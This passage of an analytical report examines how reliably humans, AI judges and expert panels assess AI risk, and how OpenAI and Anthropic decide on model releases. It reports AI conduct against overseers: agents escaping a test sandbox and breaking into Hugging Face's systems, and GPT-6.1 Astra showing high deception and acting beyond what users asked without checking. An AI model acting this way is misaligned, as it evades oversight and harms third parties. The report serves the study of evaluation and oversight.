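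Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two people and five AI models to judge whether later research had answered 90 questions, most of them written by AI systems. The two people barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.17. The AI models agreed with the more experienced person at 0.17 to 0.26, but the frontier models agreed with one another at 0.60. Checking the AI judges only against each other would have overestimated their reliability about threefold. With just two human raters, the 0.17 may partly reflect one person's unusual reading of the categories. But MA-Bench shows the same pattern with a larger panel. Its three AI judges agreed with each other at 0.61 to 0.70 and with the majority of planners at only 0.34 to 0.54.

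Adding more AI judges does not reliably close this gap. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram in which two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A single AI judge reached 0.57, and a group of three reached 0.43. This fits the earlier evidence that AI judges often make the same mistakes.

AI judges may be more trustworthy for comparing systems than for giving absolute scores. Mao's comparisons between ways of generating questions came out the same under three judges, and the judges in MA-Bench ranked ten models in nearly the same order. But agreement between AI judges can't rule out a shared preference for one model's style, which would distort the ranking.

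An AI judge may be most useful on a human panel for finding cases that people should look at again. In the myeloma study, the 11 errors in the answer key were found only because an AI system's answers differed from it. An organiser could send another expert every case where the judge and the human graders disagree, plus a random sample of cases where they agree.

### Reporting agreement

Developers' published agreement figures are often hard to interpret. Caban's survey includes two older examples. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human rankings of its outputs, 40 contractors agreed 72–77% of the time. If each comparison had two equally likely results, this would correspond to a kappa of about 0.44 to 0.54, but OpenAI gave no figure corrected for chance. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 for ratings on a five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa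 ignores the order of the points, so it may understate the raters' consistency.

Caban judged that only 11 of the 55 papers used a suitable statistic and explained it. Of the other 44, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure, 11 used a statistic that did not fit their design, five gave only a raw percentage, and two chose a suitable statistic but did not say what level they considered acceptable. This makes 80% of the papers deficient, though the four coders' own estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Five of the 55 papers had no ratings of their own to check. If these five are all among the 26, then 21 of the remaining 50 papers (42%) should have reported a chance-corrected figure but did not.

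For the survey, Caban required the three AI coders to quote the sentence on which they based each answer. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. Asking any grader, human or AI, to quote the relevant passage is an easy check, as long as somebody then looks it up.

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For each item, a report can meet a minimum requirement or earn full credit. The table summarises the items on graders, which apply to tests that are not multiple choice.

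| Subject | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Human grading process | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were reading | Number of graders per answer and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha |
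| AI grader | The underlying model | Any changes made to it |
| AI grading process | Instructions and grading criteria | An example prompt, and how many scores the developer collected and combined |
| Check on the AI grader | Whether the developer compared it with experts or another AI grader | An agreement statistic and the share of answers checked, or a reason for not checking |

These requirements, especially those on the number of graders per answer and the method for settling disagreements, would make the evidence on grading much easier to assess. But several are too weak. A developer can meet the minimum on human agreement by calling it high without giving a number. Developers can also get full credit with a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of scores and so misses differences in strictness like the one between Raters A and C. The standard also allows a comparison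 with another AI grader, the kind of check that would have overstated reliability threefold in Mao's study.

A developer could fix most of these problems by reporting a few more numbers. It could report how far individual graders agreed before any discussion, using a statistic that counts differences in strictness as disagreement, and give separate figures for the highest-risk outputs. It could also report how many answers the graders disagreed on and how many it excluded. In an invented example in the STREAM standard, graders differ on 23% of questions and the developer excludes 7% of responses, but the standard does not explicitly require these counts. A report may get full credit even if its graders hardly agreed, because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests.

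## Expert surveys and Delphi panels on risks from AI

Unlike graders, who can reread a chatbot's reply when they disagree about it, experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 have nothing similar to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to collect such estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries. The experts judged 24 risks from AI, including fraud, unemployment, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

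### Who took part, and what they saw

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried about AI than other experts. About two-thirds of the panel worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine members worked at frontier AI companies. Few members therefore had a commercial stake in the answers, but probably few had seen developers' unpublished test results either.

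The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, except in one question that asked all of them to choose their top three concerns. The number who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. Specialists didn't always exaggerate the importance of their own field. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among all the experts' top concerns, but 20th for severity when specialists rated it. The experts' top concerns varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, about twice the 12.5% that each risk would get if everyone picked three at random.

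The first round took place in September 2025. In October, the experts saw histograms of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments, and could change their answers. They did the same in November with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Two details of the procedure could have affected the final answers. In an example of the feedback, a language model's summary appeared above the 12 expert comments. This saves time, but a poor summary would mislead everyone in the same way. The later rounds also started with each expert's earlier answers filled in, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert was confident or in a hurry.

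Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the feedback had much effect, or whether any apparent convergence came partly from 58 experts dropping out. The researchers have published their data, so others could investigate both questions.

### When the experts counted as agreeing

The experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and how responsible those groups are for addressing it, on scales from 1 to 5. The study's main text defines consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself. A supplementary file puts the second threshold at 50%, and the figure captions include only the first condition. If 55% of the experts answer 5, 40% answer 4 and 5% answer 3, the median is 5, and 95% of the answers are within one point of it but only 55% are on it. This is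 a consensus under the supplementary file's thresholds but not under the main text's.

The exact consensus rule affects the study's finding that experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. A median of 5 on this scale means that at least half of the experts answered 5, which makes the second condition much easier to meet. In the middle of the scale, answers can spread in both directions. If 30% answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4, everyone is within a point of the median, but there is no consensus. The rule therefore explains part of this contrast, unless the researchers applied only the first condition, which is easier to meet in the middle.

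The experts usually agreed that AI users and the affected public were highly vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that better evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, but responsibility is largely a question of values.

### What a 20% chance of catastrophe means

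Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts made these estimates twice, once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks and once assuming that organisations and governments would take practical, cost-effective ones. The study did not apply a consensus rule to the estimates. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

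| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

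The ranking is much less informative than the individual figures. The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points on severity, but by almost nine percentage points in their chance of catastrophe.

The intervals show how uncertain the average is, not how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, where 120 people claimed expertise, the interval implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. That is more than the average of 21.5%, so the estimates must have been very lopsided. The figures would look similar if four-fifths of the experts had said 9% and the rest about 70%, so hardly anyone may have given an estimate close to the average.

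The intervals probably also understate how much a second panel's average could differ. The researchers calculated them by resampling the experts, which treats the experts' answers as independent. But the experts had seen one another's answers before the final round. In grant review, agreement within a panel that has exchanged views is a poor predictor of what another panel will decide.

Some of the disagreement may have come from different readings of the question. One expert doubted that practical measures could keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years without any single disaster. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The thresholds for different kinds of harm also may not match, since a million deaths is equivalent to $100 billion only if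 each death counts the same as a loss of $100,000.

These results are difficult to compare with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues describe them as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but by that standard forecasts of 2% and 20% would be consistent. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were judging far larger disasters, in one case at least 800 million deaths. Previous research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. These forecasts all run to 2030, so it is too early to say which group was more accurate.

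### From a benchmark score to annual damage

A narrower question is easier to divide into parts that people can check. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of cyberattack and estimated how much AI would increase the damage from each. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to help with one of these models, using the IDEA protocol. It covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The model multiplies four quantities:

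annual damage = number of groups × attacks per group × probability of success × damage per attack

Without AI, this comes to 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Each input is itself an estimate. For the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the rest broke in through software flaws. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

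The probability of success is also a product of the probabilities of the individual steps. A group has to get into the network (60%), run its software (50%), gain higher privileges (70%), spread to other machines (65%) and encrypt the data (80%). Multiplying these by the probabilities of four easier steps gives 6.4%.

The first of these steps shows how a benchmark score affects the final figure:

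1. The researchers chose BountyBench, a test in which AI agents look for real flaws in software. They ranked its 47 tasks by difficulty, with the help of a language model.
2. The best agent they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.
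3. They asked how likely a group would be to get into a network with the help of an AI that could solve every task up to a given level. At the agent's level, the most likely value was 66%, and for an AI that could solve all the tasks it was 77%.
4. They put these values into the model. If nothing else changed, annual damage would rise from $102 million to about $113 million at 66%, and to about $130 million at 77%.

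The percentages in the third step came from simulated experts, because the study publishes only summary measures of the human panel's estimates. The last step also simplifies the full model, which takes 100,000 random samples from the experts' wide ranges. The 90% range around the 66% ran from 18% to 93%.

One weakness is the conversion in the second step. The agent had failed 12 of the 14 tasks that it should be able to solve according to the model, and had solved three much harder ones. Some benchmarks also have little to do with what they are used to predict. For example, the researchers used Cybench, another set of hacking puzzles, to estimate the size of ransom payments, though they admit that the two are probably not closely related.

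### How far the nine specialists disagreed

In each round, every specialist made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and gave a reason for each estimate. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds, which took place in an online workshop.

The specialists disagreed much more about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the amount of damage than about probabilities. Their disagreement about these quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. This greatly affects the final figure because these quantities have no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%. Even if AI made it certain that every group would get into the network, that step alone would raise annual damage only to about $170 million. But a specialist who expects twice as many groups, twice as many attacks per group and twice as much damage per attack will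 predict eight times the total damage.

The specialists' combined forecast was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile of the samples. The model gives all nine specialists equal weight and takes every quantity in a sample from the same person, so one specialist whose estimates are all high can dominate the mean. If eight specialists predicted damage of $150 million and the ninth predicted $5 billion, the mean would be about $690 million and the median $150 million. Anyone using such a forecast should therefore look at the individual predictions and the reasons for the highest ones.

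Some individual estimates showed signs of misunderstanding or inattention. One specialist gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and the researchers suspect that person had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across specialists, with a mean of 0.38. The researchers suggest that specialists with low correlations may be consistently over- or underconfident. A low correlation could also come from a specialist who knows something the others don't, and so has good reason to give a narrow range far from the average.

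The workshop helped show why people disagreed. Some specialists expected AI to bring many new groups into ransomware by making the technical work easier. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle. Joining an established gang also takes trust and money. LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Investigators could look into this by finding out why would-be partners fail to join. The specialists also disagreed about ransom payments. Some thought AI could help criminals find more damaging data and negotiate better, while others thought payments depend mainly on the victim's finances and policies.

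Specialists might also be too willing to accept numbers that the organiser gives them. Murray and colleagues report testing this in their companion paper on the method. They sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting arguments, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one person and three false values are too few to rule out anchoring. A larger test could vary the size of the errors and also count how often reviewers reject correct values.

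### Panels simulated by language models

The human panel covered only the ransomware model, one of nine, because the process took weeks or months of specialists' time. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human panel.

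| | Simulated experts compared with people |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Numbers of groups and attacks, amounts of damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total damage | Much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread between experts | Narrower |
| Effect of a more capable AI | Sometimes a lower estimate of risk |

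The close match on probabilities is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model multiplies those probabilities by the quantities on which people and simulated experts differed most.

The simulated experts also produced odd results in two of the nine models, where using current AI reduced the expected damage. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that, where the baseline had a long tail of very damaging outcomes, they often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range, which lowered the mean even when they expected little change. An organiser could catch this problem by asking simulated experts to reproduce the baseline first.

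All five simulated experts were the same language model with different instructions. A persona can change which considerations the model mentions, but it doesn't give it new training or evidence. If the model underestimates how many new criminals AI will attract, all five personas probably will too. Their errors could easily be as correlated as those of the AI judges discussed earlier, in which case adding more personas would hardly help.

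Two of Murray and colleagues' results fit the explanation, though they didn't measure this correlation. The simulated experts differed less from one another than the people did, and a second round of estimates brought no clear improvement. A second round can help people because they know different things and can learn from one another, but five copies of one model have little new information to exchange. Using models from several developers would probably help only a little, as with AI judges.

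A simulated panel could also agree with a human panel and still be wrong, because the language model has probably learned from many of the same public reports on cybercrime that specialists read, and both could repeat the same errors. The tests that Lorenz and Fritz propose for simulated panels, including questions with known answers, are more informative than agreement. To measure shared errors, an organiser would also have to check whether the personas miss the same questions.

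### Checking estimates of events that have not happened

The main weakness of all these estimates is that most of the risks have no observed frequency, so nobody can check whether experts who converge are right.

The ransomware model is a partial exception, because some figures exist for the world without much AI. The researchers scaled up the ransoms in their baseline to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. That is a reasonable match for such a rough model, but the comparison tests only a small part of the model, because ransoms make up about a fifth of the estimated damage and most of the rest is the cost of recovery. Errors can also cancel out, since twice as many groups with half as many attacks each would give the same total.

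Even this kind of check is much harder for the effect of AI. The model assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and does not include in detail how defenders would respond. If ransomware damage doubled next year, the cause might be AI or companies taking longer to fix software flaws. If damage stayed the same, better defences might have hidden a large effect of AI.

The forecasts in the 272-expert study will be hard to check even after September 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, so on average they expected at least 2.1 of the risks to cause a catastrophe. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 89%. If they depended almost entirely on the same underlying events, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure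 for the most likely single risk. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the forecasts if the risks were independent, but hardly any evidence if they depended on the same events.

Defenders of these methods can reply that estimates are still open to challenge if experts explain them. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words such as "significant". Some evidence supports this. Comments in the 272-expert study showed that participants had understood the questions about AI welfare differently, so the researchers left those ratings out of their main figures. In the ransomware workshop, a vague disagreement about the number of criminals turned into a question about what stops people from joining a gang.

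This is a good argument for collecting experts' reasons, but reasons are more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming that a number is right. An expert may explain sensibly why AI will help attackers and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much. Asking experts for ranges helps only if someone later scores the ranges against true values, as in Cooke's model.

Test questions would provide more direct evidence, but neither study reports using them to score its experts. An organiser could add 20 questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as the total of ransom payments, the number of active ransomware gangs or the number of BountyBench tasks that a new model will solve. The results could show whether experts who predict catastrophe are better or worse at near-term forecasts than their colleagues. They could also identify experts whose estimates are consistently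 too high or too narrow, although they would not prove that anyone can predict rare disasters.

Organisers can also test whether such estimates are repeatable, without waiting for any outcome, by dividing the experts at random into two panels that see only their own members' ratings and comments. Saeri and colleagues had enough experts to do this. If one panel's average for dangerous capabilities had ended at 12% and the other's at 30%, readers would have known not to rely on either figure. Even for environmental harm, which had only 34 experts, each panel would have had about 17 members, nearly twice the number who estimated the damage from ransomware.

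## Case reports: who judges the evidence before a model is released

A survey of 272 experts can easily be split into two panels, but decisions about releasing a model normally go to one group inside the company that built it. That group decides once and doesn't publish its members' individual judgments. The evidence on these decisions consists of companies' written rules, accounts of particular cases, and reports by the few outsiders who have seen internal data. It can show who had the power to stop a release, but without preliminary scores or a second panel, it can't show how much the reviewers agreed before they met or whether another group would have decided differently.

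### OpenAI's internal reviewers

OpenAI describes its process in two overlapping documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, covers the most severe risks from its models. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

Before a model is released, staff run automated tests that give a rough indication of its dangerous abilities. They may also consider evidence from outside evaluators and from experts who try to make the model misbehave. The company then decides which risk tier the model has reached, using what it calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence. Several bodies can help decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

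| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company | Recommends safeguards |
| Leadership | Senior executives | Approves or rejects the recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Part-time members of the nonprofit's board | Can require changes or halt a release |
| Outside experts | People whom OpenAI chooses to consult | May give an opinion if asked |

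Test scores alone can't determine a model's risk tier, because OpenAI defines the tiers in words. The lowest tier for biological and chemical risk covers models that give experts at most "minor uplift", and the next covers models that give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats. Two reviewers could read the same results and choose different tiers, much as NIH panels differed over what made an application "excellent". Reviewers have even less guidance on loss of control over a model, because OpenAI calls most of its tiers for that risk exploratory.

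OpenAI handles some of this uncertainty by treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. It did so in August 2026, when tests and expert assessments suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, had made a large advance in hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's critical level. Like a veto, this approach produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangers, and someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a model as over the threshold.

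The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not state whether members of the Safety Advisory Group record their own judgments before hearing anyone else's. It also gives no voting rule, although the choice between a majority and a veto can change the outcome, and it does not require dissent to be recorded. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on governance. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* allows employees to report worries about AI safety without retaliation, but a complaints channel is a poor substitute for a record of votes. If seven advisers recommended a release by four to three, the executives and board members above them would need to know that the vote was close.

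Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, calls this encouraging but doubts that the committee is independent enough. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the company's board, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it has none, the committee probably has to rely on the company's account of the evidence and may repeat the company's mistakes.

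### A judgment that turned out to be wrong

Events in 2026 showed clearly that one of OpenAI's safety judgments was wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server, resumed its hacking tests three days later, and learned that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

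Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a group that campaigns for more oversight has a reason to favor this interpretation. But some warning signs were clear at the time, and OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. Nobody has published what each responder thought on June 27. If one of them wanted to stop the test and the others didn't, the lesson is about how the group combined its judgments. If they all thought it was safe to continue, adding more people with the same training and information might have made no difference.

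This incident happened during development, so a panel that met just before release would have been too late to prevent it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes this point about outside testers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, these testers often saw only the finished model. The paper adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. A reviewer who reads only the finished model's test results can't tell whether the company's monitors were switched on.

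OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. It paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. It also added an alignment evaluation, which tests how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend and can block a model before employees start using it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, though OpenAI denied that the new measures were simply a reaction to the attack.

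### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

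The decision shows that poor safety results have outweighed OpenAI's commercial interest in a launch at least once. Outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended this decision, whether the board's committee asked for it, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model with extra safeguards. The model may have failed a fixed test, which would have required hardly any judgment, or a group may have weighed mixed results.

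The word "quite" suggests that the model only narrowly fell short. If so, a second panel might well have approved it, since the committees at NeurIPS often disagreed about borderline papers. But the phrase may just be a polite way to describe a clear failure, and high levels of deception don't sound borderline. Test scores, the required level and the range of reviewers' opinions would help show which reading is right.

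Press coverage also overrepresents decisions to shelve a model, because a model that passes by one vote looks like any other release. A researcher would need records of both shelved and approved models to judge how well OpenAI's reviewers tell safe models from unsafe ones. The company could collect some evidence itself by giving a second group a mix of unlabeled transcripts from GPT-6.1 Astra and models it had released. If this group also singled out GPT-6.1 Astra as unacceptable, the original decision would look more repeatable.

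### A second reading of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's rules give outsiders a more definite role. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes risk reports on its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go beyond the usual test results to assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing. They also assess marginal risk, roughly the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

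Anthropic (2026) says that, since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The approval requirement makes it harder for Anthropic to pick sympathetic reviewers. Employees can report possible violations of the policy or ask about them informally. The changes listed on Anthropic's policy page do not include independent first judgments, a voting rule for reviewers or a record of dissent.

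One of the hardest questions for these reviewers is how much AI is speeding up AI research. In February, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of its threshold for AI research, it admitted that the decision required more subjective judgment than it would like. In April it clarified that the current threshold concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Some readers had thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. The policy gives the example of two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happening in one year.

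METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then made its own estimate from Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, it put the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

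METR's estimate does not by itself show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Suppose that models gained 10 points a year on some scale in METR's earlier period and now gain 20, and that AI assistance accounts for seven of the extra ten points. Without that assistance the pace would be 13, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.5, less than a doubling. But progress may have been slower over 2018–2024, in which case 20 points a year could be well over double the pace of that period. Well-specified tasks are also only part of overall capability. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

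On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies if a company observes the acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic based its decision on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic gave a different reason from METR's and had three more months of evidence than in August.

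METR's review gave the public an estimate that Anthropic had not made, along with a specific criticism of Anthropic's report. The review was less independent than a second panel at NeurIPS, because METR used Anthropic's data and could see Anthropic's earlier conclusion. If that conclusion influenced METR, it would probably have moved METR's judgment closer to Anthropic's, so METR's criticism is more convincing than an endorsement would have been.

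Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. That is a reasonable concern about a technology that Anthropic considers dangerous. But outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR could have made a mistake. Anthropic could let another evaluator read the full evidence under the same restrictions, without seeing METR's estimate first, and publish only the second estimate. This would show whether two qualified readers agreed and would reveal almost nothing about research methods.

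### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out what they think such work requires.

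OpenAI announced its first agreements in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those terms meet some of the letter's conditions better than others.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
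| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Direct contact with the company's board | Transluce can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the unredacted report |
| Redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
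| Public findings | Transluce controls the report but can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce itself says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge. OpenAI may expand the six-week pilot, since the company and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

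The rule about internal-only models would matter most in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, which showed the most worrying behaviour and which OpenAI never released. An evaluator under Transluce's terms could not have published any results about it. The board's committee would still have received them, but the public would have learned less about Astra than about the other models.

The four evaluators will also study different questions. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and use inside the company. Dividing the work this way covers more questions, but if each team judges different evidence, nobody can tell whether a favourable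 report reflects a safe practice or a lenient evaluator.

The letter addresses part of this problem by asking companies to embed several organisations and let them disclose how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees. Readers would see disagreement that a joint report might hide. However, a company could satisfy this request by assigning one organisation to each type of risk, so that no two organisations judged the same risk. The letter also doesn't ask evaluators to record their conclusions before they read the company's.

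Transluce and Apollo are both interested in whether evaluations bring out bad behaviour, so OpenAI could fix both problems by having each independently rate the same few hundred transcripts before discussing them. Their level of agreement would help readers judge the rest of their findings, especially if they reported it in the detail that a good standard for graders requires.

### Industry bodies, state law and government assessors

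Other proposals would move some of the judging outside individual companies. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry supervises its own brokers.

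A shared body could have the same reviewers judge models from several companies, which would make comparisons fairer and let the reviewers build up a record of past cases. But if the industry pays for the body and chooses its leaders, the body may set thresholds that no member company will fail. A single body with a single method would also repeat any mistake in that method on every model.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, has suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals have the right skills and good reason to look hard for faults. But they also have reason to exaggerate those faults to delay a competitor's product, or to be lenient with a company that will soon test their own models. A panel drawn from several rivals would limit any one company's influence, especially if each had to submit its findings before seeing the others'.

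California's Senate Bill 53 takes another approach. The law relies on frontier AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law, argues that companies have much of the technical expertise and that detailed rules could soon be out of date. It also calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Otherwise, the state may receive many documents from companies but have too few people who can tell whether the documents are right.

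OpenAI supports two California bills that would add to this system, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. According to Rubio-Licht, it also backs the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. A company can currently end its pilot or narrow the scope whenever it likes, and a legal requirement would solve that problem.

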